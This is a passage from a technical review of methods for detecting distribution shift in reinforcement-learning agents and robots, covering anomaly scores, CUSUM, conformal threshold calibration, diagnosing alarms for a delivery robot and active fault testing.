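A smudge on a camera lens distorts many consecutive observations in a similar way. Nasvytis and colleagues argued that earlier detectors would miss such faults because they judged each step separately, and they built a test in which the noise changes only its correlation. Agents first trained with independent noise. At a random time, the noise then switched to the form

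Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where ε is fresh random noise and φ sets how much of the previous value remains. Another version linked each value to the one two steps earlier. The researchers state that the size of the noise stayed constant. With φ = 0.95, as in their illustration, this requires rescaling, because the formula otherwise produces about ten times the variance of ε.

PEDM, the detector that keeps the closest of many predicted next states, did little better than chance. Its AUROC averaged 0.59 when the noise affected observations and 0.57 when it affected states. The main exception was one-step correlation in the observations of Reacher, a simulated arm, where AUROC averaged 0.84.

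Their own detector, DEXTER, examines the last ten observations together. For each state variable, it computes hundreds of statistics, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores these statistics. It repeatedly splits the training data at random values and gives a high score to points that can be separated from the rest in a few splits. DEXTER averages the scores over all the variables.

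Aljaafari and colleagues reduced the hundreds of statistics to two in DEEDEE. One is the mean of the ten-step window, and the other is the similarity between the latest value and the earlier ones:

similarity = 1.5 × exp(−d / σ²)

d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and the others, and σ is a scale the designer tunes. The table shows averages of the AUROC scores they report, taken over 12 settings for each of the first two rows and five for each of the others.

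| Disturbance | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in observations, CartPole and Reacher | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Correlated noise in states, CartPole and Reacher | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Minor changes to actions, masses or forces, Reacher | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Severe changes to actions, masses or forces, Reacher | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. Aljaafari and colleagues write that it beat PEDM in all 12 settings with noisy observations, but in their reported scores it lost one, with 0.82 against PEDM's 0.87.

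They do not explain why two statistics that ignore the order of past values can detect correlation. One explanation is that correlated values cancel less when averaged. The mean of ten independent noise values has a standard deviation 0.32 times that of a single value. With φ = 0.95 and noise of the same size, the figure is 0.92. Correlated values also stay closer together, so the expected sum of squared differences falls from 18 times the noise variance to about 4. Both statistics therefore respond to correlation even if the noise is no larger.

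Nasvytis and colleagues also added CUSUM to DEXTER and PEDM. When CartPole's observations had medium noise with one-step correlation, DEXTER took 13 steps on average to detect it and PEDM took 133. PEDM was faster for severe changes to CartPole's physics or actions, detecting them within 1 to 3 steps, while DEXTER took 50 to 200. A practical detector could run a one-step check for large faults alongside a slower check for subtle ones.

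Their version of CUSUM subtracts the average normal score from each new score, but no slack. This may be acceptable in episodes of 200 steps, but it would cause frequent false alarms on a robot that runs all day. The published procedure also sets the threshold using a sum that can go below zero, although the detector keeps its sum at or above zero. If the scores were independent, this mismatch would roughly double the false-alarm rate, from the intended 1% of episodes to about 2%.

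DEXTER and DEEDEE ignore the reward, as PEDM does, so they cannot detect a change in the reward rule alone. Neither can the measures in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025), which compare whole sequences of states. One of them counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. If a robot's usual route is A, B, C, D and today's is A, B, D, the distance is 1. Lee and Shim point out that random transitions can alter the route even when the rules are the same.

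### Brief shifts, rare states and learning agents

Every method that accumulates evidence lets the agent keep acting under the new conditions for a while. If one wrong step could injure someone, even a delay of 15 steps may be too long, and the designer has to rely on checks that work within a single step.

A shift can also end before the sum reaches its threshold. In the CUSUM example with a slack of 2.5, a drop of 5 in the mean adds 2.5 per step on average. If the drop lasts five steps, it adds about 12.5, half the threshold. Once the drop ends, the sum falls at the same rate.

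Rare states cause a similar problem. Suppose the reward drops by 5 in one aisle that the robot visits every 50th step. Over all steps, the average error shifts by only 0.1, a shift that takes 22,500 steps to reach three standard errors. A separate sum for that aisle reaches the same threshold after nine visits, or 450 steps. But separate sums for hundreds of aisles create hundreds of chances for a false alarm, so the designer has to group states that are likely to change together.

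An agent that is still learning erases the evidence of a shift as it updates its estimates. If it moves its estimate by a tenth of the error at each visit, a shift of 5 produces average errors of 5, 4.5, 4.05 and so on. After seven visits, the average error is smaller than the slack of 2.5, and the shift has added only about 8.6 to the sum, far short of 25. If the estimates were frozen, the shift would keep adding 2.5 per visit.

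Learning can also cause false alarms, because value estimates that are still being learned produce errors with the same sign for many steps. A frozen copy of the estimates gives the detector a stable reference while the agent keeps learning. The copy becomes less useful as the policy changes, since the agent reaches states and chooses actions for which the old estimates were never accurate. Refreshing the copy solves that problem, but each refresh can hide a slow shift by including it in the new reference.

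## Setting thresholds for a known false-alarm rate

A score becomes an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Designers usually have plenty of normal data but few examples of the shifts they want to catch, so they tend to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate first and then use the scores on normal data to set the threshold.

### Three threshold rules

The simplest rule is to set the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations above the average score under normal conditions. This needs little data, but the false-alarm rate depends on the shape of the score distribution, and heavy tails can make it several times higher.

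A percentile rule requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. If the threshold is the 99th percentile of held-out normal scores, about 1% of normal steps will score above it.

Another option is to set the threshold at the highest score recorded during normal operation, but the false-alarm rate then depends on the length of the recording. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest of 1,000 is typically about 3.4 standard deviations from zero, and the largest of 100,000 about 4.5. A single sensor glitch in the recording can also raise the threshold permanently. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues used a high percentile for most detectors but the maximum for PEDM, and PEDM's alarms often came late as a result.

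All three rules need data that the detector did not train on. Scores on the training data are usually too low, so a threshold based on them is usually too low as well.

### One threshold for quiet and noisy steps

Suppose 90% of an agent's steps have noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 10% have noise with a standard deviation of 5. The pooled variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4, so the pooled standard deviation is 1.84 and a three-standard-deviation threshold is 5.53. The table compares how this threshold and two alternatives perform if the noise is normal.

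| Alarm when | False alarms, quiet steps | False alarms, noisy steps | Shift of 4 caught, quiet steps | Shift of 4 caught, noisy steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error exceeds 5.53 | Almost none | 27% | 6% | 41% |
| Raw error exceeds 11.06 | Almost none | 2.7% | Almost none | 8% |
| Standardised error exceeds 3 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 84% | 1.4% |

With a threshold of 5.53, the detector fires on about 2.7% of all normal steps, ten times the 0.27% a designer would expect from three standard deviations. Nearly all of these alarms come from the noisy steps. In a quiet state, the detector misses a shift of 4 about 94% of the time, even though that shift is four times the usual noise.

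A percentile rule does not solve the problem. Setting the threshold at 11.06, the 99.73rd percentile of the pooled errors, makes the overall false-alarm rate exactly 0.27%. But the noisy steps still cause all the false alarms, and the detector now misses the shift in quiet states.

Dividing each error by its own standard deviation gives quiet and noisy steps the same false-alarm rate. The detector then catches most shifts of 4 in quiet states but very few in noisy ones, where such a shift is only 0.8 standard deviations. A single noisy step provides too little evidence to detect such a shift, so the detector has to combine errors from several steps. The false-alarm rate also depends on accurate noise estimates. If every estimated σ is 20% too low, 1.6% of normal steps exceed the threshold instead of 0.27%.

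### From steps to episodes

A rate of 0.27% per step sounds low, but an agent takes many steps. In 1,000 normal steps it gives 2.7 false alarms on average. If the steps are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm in T steps is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

which is 93% here. The table repeats the calculation for stricter rates and adds the threshold on the standardised error that each one requires.

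| Rate per step | Average false alarms in 1,000 steps | Chance of at least one | Threshold, normal noise | Threshold, Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | 2.7 | 93% | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 1% | 4.4 | 8.1 |

The shape of the noise matters more as the rate gets stricter.

False alarms often cluster because errors at neighbouring steps are correlated. Clustering doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it lowers the chance that an episode has any. If an average of 2.7 false alarms per episode came in runs of ten, there would be 0.27 runs per episode on average, and about 24% of episodes would contain at least one.

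Converting the rate into the average time between false alarms also helps. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses a rate of 0.1% and calculates that data sampled every 10 seconds would produce a false alarm about once every three hours. At the same rate, a robot that takes 20 steps per second would have one every 50 seconds.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a score into a p-value by ranking it among the scores of n normal calibration cases:

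p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large) / (n + 1)

If 3 of 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the new one, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. When the new case is normal, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the probability that it is in the top four is 0.04. A detector that raises an alarm when the p-value is at most 0.01 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, whatever the distribution of scores.

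With n calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 0.1% threshold needs at least 999 cases and a 0.001% threshold needs at least 99,999. The maximum rule, which fires only when a score exceeds every calibration score, is the same as requiring this smallest p-value, so its false-alarm rate is about 1/(n + 1).

The method controls the false-alarm rate with any score, even one that detects shifts poorly. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that this guarantee comes from the calibration procedure, not the detector. Even a random number generator used as the score would meet the target false-alarm rate, but it would flag shifts no more often than normal steps.

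The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets a designer might have collected. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress that a designer has only one set, which may give a higher false-alarm rate than the average. Their formula implies that with 999 cases and a 0.1% threshold, the true false-alarm rate is above 0.2% about 14% of the time. With 9,999 cases, this happens about 0.5% of the time. They also offer a correction that raises the p-values to account for this variation. With 1,000 cases and 90% confidence, it raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046.

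### Steps within an episode are not exchangeable

The ranking argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of their scores is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Steps within an episode generally don't, because large errors tend to follow other large errors and normal scores can change over the course of the episode. In undisturbed LunarLander episodes, six of the eight detectors that Mittag and colleagues tested tended to score later steps higher than earlier ones.

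Correlation between steps may change the false-alarm rate per step only slightly. In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) simulated errors that were correlated over t steps and calibrated the predicted range on n steps. Errors fell outside that range more often than the target rate, by an amount roughly proportional to t/n. Barber and Pananjady also proved a bound for series whose statistics stay constant over time and whose correlations fade. A long recording can therefore give nearly the right rate per step, but the formula for independent steps still does not convert it into a rate per episode.

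Calibrating on whole episodes avoids the conversion. The designer records the highest score in each normal episode and ranks a new episode's highest score among them. An episode triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score crosses the threshold, so correlations within the episode don't matter. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* proves the resulting bound on false alarms per episode. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives a similar bound for episodes no longer than a fixed maximum length, since a longer episode has more chances to produce a high score. For a robot that runs all day, the designer can treat each hour as an episode and reset any running sums at the start of each one.

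This method needs at least 99 normal episodes to guarantee a 1% false-alarm rate. The real-robot tasks in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* had only ten each, so no finite threshold could guarantee a rate below 1 in 11, or 9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the plain percentile of its calibration episodes, without the correction for the new case, and accordingly treats its error rate as approximate. With only ten episodes and a 10% target, skipping the correction sets the threshold at the second-highest score, which a new normal episode exceeds 18% of the time.

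Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, calibrated a detector for a two-armed robot on seven normal episodes at a time, aiming to pass 85% of normal episodes. Over 32 random splits of the data, their best detector passed 87.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Chance alone could explain this spread. If the threshold is the highest of seven scores and the detector is tested on seven more normal episodes, the expected pass rate is 87.5%, with a standard deviation of 16 points.

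A constant threshold can be too high for most of an episode if one phase, such as grasping an object, always produces high scores. A time-varying threshold adds a margin to the average normal score at each step. To keep the false-alarm guarantee, the designer computes the averages from some of the calibration episodes and sets the margin using the largest deviation in each of the others. The drawback is more false alarms when the robot does its subtasks at a different speed or in a different order.

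*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* compared both methods with a simpler rule that sets a separate standard-deviation threshold for each step. The simpler rule detected failures earlier but caused more false alarms. Using this rule, the main method flagged an average of 35% of successful runs across five tasks, compared with target rates of 1% to 10%. The rule does not account for the many chances for an alarm within an episode, and most of the test runs used deliberately altered conditions.

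### Separate calibration for each noise level

The mixed-noise example shows that the overall false-alarm rate can be correct even when the rates for different steps vary widely. Conformal prediction on pooled raw errors has the same weakness. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) demonstrates this with six groups of simulated data whose background level rises from one group to the next. The average p-value of normal data should be 0.5, but pooled calibration gave averages from 0.66 in the group with the lowest background to 0.33 in the group with the highest. Calibrating each group separately, known as Mondrian calibration, gave an average of 0.5 in all six.

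*Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) states the theorem that if the scores within each group are exchangeable, the error rate holds within each group as well as overall. The designer has to define the groups before looking at the calibration scores, and each group needs enough data of its own. In the mixed-noise example, a 0.1% threshold for the noisy steps needs 999 noisy steps, which takes about 10,000 steps of recording. Dividing errors by σ first helps because states with different noise levels can then share a group.

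Running several alarms at once also changes the false-alarm rate. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* uses a detector that fires only when two scores both cross their thresholds, so its false-alarm rate cannot exceed that of either score. In that paper, firing when either score crossed its threshold caught every failure but caused false alarms very often. A detector that has to tell causes apart can't require agreement, because a new reward rule may affect only the reward residual. Instead, the designer can divide the permitted rate among the alarms. If four alarms each have a rate of 0.25% per episode, their combined rate is at most 1%, however correlated they are, but they need at least 399 calibration episodes instead of the 99 needed for one alarm at 1%.

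### A conditional autoencoder with a detection guarantee

Prashant and colleagues aim to guarantee a minimum detection rate instead of a maximum false-alarm rate. They use conditional autoencoders, which are networks that compress the next state and then reconstruct it with the help of the current state. Familiar transitions should have small reconstruction errors and unusual ones large errors. The detector works in four steps:

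1. Train five autoencoders on transitions of the trained agent in its training environment.
2. Record more normal steps, compute all five errors at each step, and sort all the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a number δ, and set the threshold so that a share δ of the sorted errors lies below it.
4. Raise an alarm at a new step if none of the five errors is below the threshold.

Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a true-positive rate of at least 1 − δ, assuming that the calibration set is large and representative of the errors in training. At δ = 0.05, the detector should flag at least 95% of out-of-distribution transitions.

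However, the calibration set contains only normal transitions, so it directly establishes that 95% of normal errors lie above the threshold. A single autoencoder would therefore raise an alarm on 95% of normal steps. If five autoencoders had independent errors, all five would exceed the threshold on about 77% of normal steps, and the share would be higher if their errors were similar. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and they leave improvements to future work.

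The guaranteed detection rate also requires abnormal transitions to produce errors at least as large as normal ones, which is plausible but not certain. If a robot's wheels jam, its next state is the same as its current one, which may be easy to reconstruct, so the error could be small. Requiring all five errors to exceed the threshold weakens the guarantee further. If each error has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 25%, which lowers the guaranteed detection rate to 75%.

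In tests on four simulated tasks, the detector's AUROC for altered environments was 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM. These results support using the reconstruction error as a score, but they do not test the guarantee at any particular δ, because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. A designer who wants few false alarms could keep this score and raise the threshold, for example to the 99th percentile of the sorted errors.

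A guarantee on detection requires examples of what the detector should catch. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calibrates its monitor on recordings in which the situation to be recognised is labelled. It takes the hardest labelled moment in each recording and sets the threshold high enough to include most of these moments. The monitor then recognises, with a chosen probability, every moment of that situation in a new recording from the same distribution. A designer could do this with recordings of a worn motor, but the guarantee would not extend to other faults.

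### Calibration does not carry over to a shift

Data collected under normal conditions can show whether a noise estimate is accurate under those conditions. For example, if the errors are Gaussian, about 0.27% of held-out standardised errors in each group of states should exceed 3 in magnitude. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) sets a conformal threshold on a world model's uncertainty and notes that this guarantees a limit on false positives only for in-distribution data.

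The detection rate depends on the shift. In the mixed-noise example, the same well-calibrated threshold detects a shift of 4 in 84% of quiet steps and 1.4% of noisy ones. Collecting more normal data would not change either figure.

After a shift, such as a move to an unfamiliar hall, the learned noise estimate σ may also be far too low or far too high, so even the false-alarm rate is unknown.

Reward noise may change even in familiar states. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that more outcomes fall outside the predicted range if their variance increases over time. If the variance doubles, the share of errors beyond three of the old standard deviations rises from 0.27% to 3.4%. Whether the extra alarms are false depends on whether the designer counts noisier rewards as a shift worth reporting.

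Harmless changes can raise the alarm rate too. Ward and colleagues warn that their detector may react to a new background colour, and that wear and sensor drift can make the calibrated error rates wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates on successful runs of known tasks, then monitors new tasks, where it describes exchangeability as only approximate. The false-alarm rate on a new task is unknown until normal runs of that task have been recorded.

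Designers can recalibrate as conditions change, for example by giving recent scores more weight. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) describes earlier methods that multiply each score's weight by a constant factor at every time step, and proposes learning the weights instead. With a constant factor of 0.99, the weighted scores are equivalent to about 100 calibration cases, so the smallest possible p-value is about 1%. Recalibrating on recent scores can also make a slowly developing fault look normal, so designers should use only periods that an inspection or another independent check has confirmed as normal.

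## Diagnosing an alarm and choosing a response

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. A delivery robot should ignore an unlucky reward, but it should slow down on a slippery floor. Four questions, taken in order, narrow down the cause:

1. **Is the standardised reward error large?** If so, the cause may be noise, missing data or a changed rule. If not, the other questions still matter, because estimates can be badly wrong in an unfamiliar state without producing a large error.
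2. **Is the state unfamiliar, by ensemble disagreement or density?** If so, missing data are a likely cause. The learned noise level and the dynamics model are also unreliable there, so the answers to questions 1 and 3 carry little weight.
3. **Has the transition error risen?** In a familiar state, this points to changed dynamics, a rare random movement or a faulty sensor.
4. **Does the surprise persist on repeated visits?** If the errors average out to zero with their usual spread, the first one was probably noise. A lasting average error suggests a changed rule, and a wider spread around zero suggests more noise.

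The first three questions can be answered after one step. The fourth requires several visits to similar states while the estimates are frozen. If the robot receives no rewards, the diagnosis starts at question 2.

*WATCH* (2025) applies similar logic in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. It runs one detector on the model's performance and another on its inputs. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have become too unfamiliar. If only the performance detector does, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed.

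### Five situations of a delivery robot

The scores in this example are invented. In familiar corridors the robot moves 1 metre per step, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and earns 10 points per metre, with a standard deviation of 2. The reward model predicts reward from the distance the robot actually moved. Reward and transition errors are given in standard deviations, and an error beyond 3 in either direction raises an alarm. Unfamiliarity is given as a multiple of its own alarm threshold.

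| Situation | Reward error | Unfamiliarity | Transition error | Mean of next 20 reward errors | Their standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky reward | **−3.2** | 0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 | 0.9 |
| New corridor | −0.6 | **4.5** | +0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Slippery floor | +0.2 | 0.5 | **−6.0** | +0.1 | 1.0 |
| Changed payment rule | **−3.2** | 0.4 | +0.4 | **−3.1** | 1.0 |
| Noisier reward sensor | **−3.2** | 0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | **2.6** |

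Three of the situations look identical after one step. The robot moves 1.02 metres and receives 3.8 points, but the model predicts 10.2. Normal noise produces an error that large about once in 730 steps, so it will happen many times to a robot that works all day.

Repeated visits help distinguish ordinary noise, a noisier sensor and a new payment rule. Under the new rule, which pays 4 points per metre, the errors average −3. With ordinary noise, the average of three errors falls below −1.5, halfway between −3 and zero, only about 0.5% of the time. With a noisier sensor that has 2.5 times the usual spread, it does so 15% of the time. Averaging 20 errors reduces the noisier sensor's rate to 0.4%, and by then its wider spread is obvious.

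In the new corridor, the reward model predicts 12 points with a standard deviation of 5, although the true values are 10 and 2. The reward error is small only because the model overestimates the noise. The reward therefore raises no alarm, and the robot has to rely on the unfamiliarity score.

Even after 20 visits, most of the situations have a rival explanation.

| Situation | Still possible | Observation that would settle it |
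|---|---|---|
| Unlucky reward | A brief shift that has already ended | Usually not worth pursuing |
| New corridor | **Ambiguous:** different payments or physics farther along | Supervised trips through the whole corridor |
| Slippery floor | **Ambiguous:** a worn motor or a heavier load | The same command on a dry floor with no load |
| Changed payment rule | **Ambiguous:** a reward sensor that reads too low | A test delivery whose payment a person has checked |
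| Noisier reward sensor | **Ambiguous:** payments that really vary more | Two readings of the same payment |

The rewards already rule out a faulty position sensor as an alternative explanation to the slippery floor. A faulty sensor would make the reward errors average about +1.5, but they average +0.1.

A payment rule that keeps changing could also widen the spread of the errors. The order of the 20 errors is worth recording because Piray and Daw tell a changing average from noise using a correlation that depends on that order.

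### Active testing

Repeating the same drive command on a dry floor is an active test, in which the agent chooses actions for the information they provide. Repeating an action lets the agent average out noise, and changing one condition at a time lets it separate causes.

Sometimes an agent cannot detect a fault by passive observation alone. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study robots with a weakened motor that the current task hardly uses. The recorded data then look the same as a healthy robot's, and the fault appears only when a later task needs the motor. Their method sends a test movement to one motor at a time, compares the response with predictions for a healthy and a faulty motor, and updates the probability of each fault. In one comparison it detected 76% of faults, compared with 34% for randomly chosen tests. On a simulated humanoid it detected only 17%,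 fewer than some rival methods.

*GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota and colleagues, 2021) presents an agent that designs its own experiments. Its motivating example is an aircraft whose engine fails during landing. An autopilot trained in crosswinds might mistake the failure for wind and send more fuel to the engines, while an experienced pilot might swing the aircraft from side to side and discover that it responds poorly.

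The agent trains in many environments that differ in one factor, such as the weight of a block, while other factors stay fixed. A block of a new weight should not trigger an alarm, but a broken motor should. The difficulty is that a broken motor can make a light block seem heavy. The agent handles this in three steps:

1. It interacts with the new environment and picks out the training environments that seem most similar, here the ones with heavy blocks.
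2. It searches for a sequence of actions that splits all these environments, including the new one, into two clearly separate groups of outcomes.
3. If the new environment ends up alone in its group, the agent concludes that a factor it had never seen vary has changed.

Sontakke and colleagues tested this on a simulated three-fingered robot and three simulated walking or hopping robots, with ten runs per setting. On the three-fingered robot, the agent raised no false alarms and detected every change in how often the sensors updated. It detected changes in block weight or motor damping only when they were large enough. On the walking and hopping robots, it detected wind fairly easily but often missed 20% changes in body mass on two of the three. Changes in gravity were hardest to detect, especially small ones. A baseline that compared learned dynamics models detected fewer changes or gave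 more false alarms.

Some of the experiments make physical sense. The agent let itself fall to test gravity regardless of its own mass, and did headstands to test its mass regardless of friction.

The method needs access to the training environments and many trial runs in the new one, which are easier to get in a simulator than in the physical world. None of the tests changed the reward or made it noisy, so they don't show whether such an agent can tell reward noise from a change in the reward rule.

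An active test is unsafe when a plausible outcome would be irreversible, such as a fall down a staircase or a collision with a person. Tests in unfamiliar states need particular caution because the model that predicts their results is unreliable there. A parcel-carrying robot on a slippery floor could try a short, slow movement in an empty area, but not an emergency stop beside a pedestrian.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that most learning algorithms with performance guarantees essentially try every behaviour. In their alternative, the agent asks a mentor for help and transfers the answers to similar states. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the agent learns to perform well while the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks towards zero.

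### Matching the response to the cause

**Carrying on** with the current policy suits an unlucky reward and some real shifts. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026), a simulated robot could switch to specialist policies trained for a heavier body. Its original policy still scored 935 points under changed friction and 976 under doubled damping. With an option to reject the specialists, the robot kept its original policy about 99% of the time. When the body was twice as heavy, the original policy scored only 40, and the specialists did no better.

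**Collecting more data** makes sense in the new corridor because experience can correct the robot's estimates there. The robot should drive slowly or under supervision until its unfamiliarity score falls.

**Retraining** is appropriate once someone has confirmed a lasting change. If the reward sensor reads too low, retraining teaches the agent the wrong rewards, so the sensor needs repair. Retraining also helps little if the sensor has become noisier, because the average reward hasn't changed. Domberg and Schildbach's robots retrain automatically after an alarm, which leaves no time for these checks.

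The best way to retrain depends on the size of the change. In Yang's experiments with a simulated walker, discarding old data helped after gravity doubled. Between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change, the agent that discarded its old data had an average score of 459, compared with 256 for an agent that kept it. When gravity rose by only 50%, the agent that kept its data recovered to about 900, while the one that discarded it reached about 716.

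**Switching to a safe controller** makes sense when the cause of the alarm, such as a slippery floor, could do damage before the diagnosis is complete. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes a system that calculates which states a robot could soon reach and hands over control if any of them are unsafe. The safe controller must also work under the new conditions, since braking hard, for example, may be the wrong fallback on ice.

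**Asking a person** suits the payment rule, because whoever sets the payments can settle the matter at once. But people's attention is limited, and Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms train operators to ignore alerts. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert it never met in training, when each request carries a penalty.

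### Whether detection improves safety

A detector prevents harm only if its alarm comes early enough for the response to work. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (*Can you trust your Agent?*, 2024) tested this with a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. The trained arm succeeded in 99 of 100 normal episodes. They then ran 100 episodes with each of five disturbances and counted those in which the box fell to the floor or dropped more than 10 centimetres onto the table.

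Three detectors in the comparison all separated disturbed steps from normal ones well, with average AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.90. One measures the distance to the nearest recorded states, another is a recurrent network that predicts several steps ahead, and the third is PEDM, the ensemble dynamics model described earlier.

Next, they set each threshold at the 99th percentile of normal scores and chose a simple fallback, stopping the arm. Whenever the box fell, they replayed the episode, stopping the arm earlier each time until the box no longer fell. An alarm counted as a success only if it came before the last moment when stopping would have prevented the fall. The table gives the results for PEDM.

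| Disturbance | Episodes with a fall | Preventable by stopping | AUROC | Falls flagged in time | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

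Averaged over the disturbances, the detectors flagged 52% to 65% of falls in time, with false-positive rates of 81% to 85%. A false positive here is an alarm in an episode that needed no intervention, so the detector may still have correctly detected a change. Haider and colleagues conclude that such detectors are overly sensitive and cannot distinguish dangerous unknown situations from harmless ones.

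The rate for the moving box also depends on the fallback, because stopping the arm could prevent only 27 of those 68 falls. The percentages appear to include the falls that stopping could not prevent, so even a perfect detector would have scored no more than 40%. Over all five disturbances, PEDM's rates imply timely alarms for about 122 of the 151 preventable falls. The arm would have dropped far fewer boxes with the detector, but it would also have stopped in most of the episodes in which nothing was about to fall.

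### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

An unfamiliar situation can be easier than a familiar one. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) distinguishes changes that lengthen the best solution from shortcuts, which shorten it. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a classifier of census records did 9.5 percentage points better on women than on men, even though men were the familiar group.

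One remedy is to raise an alarm only when performance suffers. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, train a robot's policy together with an upper bound on its average cost, which holds with high probability under training conditions. After deployment, the robot compares its average cost over n new environments with the bound. If the excess is τ, the probability of a result at least that bad without a harmful shift is at most

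exp(−2nτ²)

For example, their grasping policy had a bound of 0.1, with a cost of 1 for a failed grasp and 0 for a success. Three failures in a row exceed the bound by an average of 0.9, which has a probability of at most exp(−4.86), or about 0.8%.

A simulated drone test used rearranged obstacles that made the task no harder. Two standard detectors flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test datasets, while the cost-based method flagged 0.1%. The cost-based method also detected strong wind on a real drone, although the policy's depth images could not show wind. Its main drawback is that it raises an alarm only after the robot fails or comes close to failing.

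In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) try to recognise harmful shifts before the outcomes are known. Their method, D3M, monitors a classifier by drawing many alternative sets of predictions from the classifier's uncertainty and finding the set that disagrees most often with its usual predictions. D3M raises an alarm if this disagreement is higher on a new batch than on nearly all held-out normal batches.

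D3M was tested on hospital records, with classifiers that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. A classifier trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. Another classifier, trained on patients aged 18 to 52, got clearly worse as the share of patients outside that range grew, and D3M detected this about as well as the best rival methods.

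D3M was less reliable on small batches. With 50 examples from a heart-disease dataset on which the classifier was known to do worse, it raised an alarm 69% of the time on average, while the best competing method reached 98%. D3M's rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs.

This evidence comes from supervised learning, where one prediction does not affect the next input, but a delivery robot's mistake can lead it into a state where further mistakes are more likely. Like ensemble disagreement, D3M would also miss a changed payment rule in a familiar corridor. The cost-based method would detect the lower payments, but only after the robot had received them. Until a detector can predict harm reliably, an unfamiliarity alarm is better suited to triggering a minor, reversible response, such as slowing down, than a full stop.

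## Testing whether a detector tells noise from shift

A detector can do well at spotting unfamiliar states even if its test includes no noisy rewards. To show that it can tell noise from shift, a tester has to vary reward noise and unfamiliarity independently, which gives four conditions: familiar and quiet, familiar and noisy, unfamiliar and quiet, and unfamiliar and noisy. The familiar noisy condition is decisive, because a detector that separates the causes should raise no more alarms there than in the familiar quiet condition. The test also needs familiar states in which the rules have changed, because a detector that measures only unfamiliarity could pass all four conditions and still miss every rule change.

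### The four-condition test

A simulated warehouse with four halls would be enough to test whether a detector tells noise from shift. The agent trains in two halls, one with steady rewards and one with noisy rewards. It stays out of the other two during training, and one of these also has steady rewards and the other noisy rewards. The noise must be present from the start of training, because noise that starts later is a shift. The agent should visit both training halls equally often, since otherwise the noisy hall may also have less data. The tester should also swap the noisy and quiet halls between runs, so that an effect of layout is not mistaken for an effect of noise.

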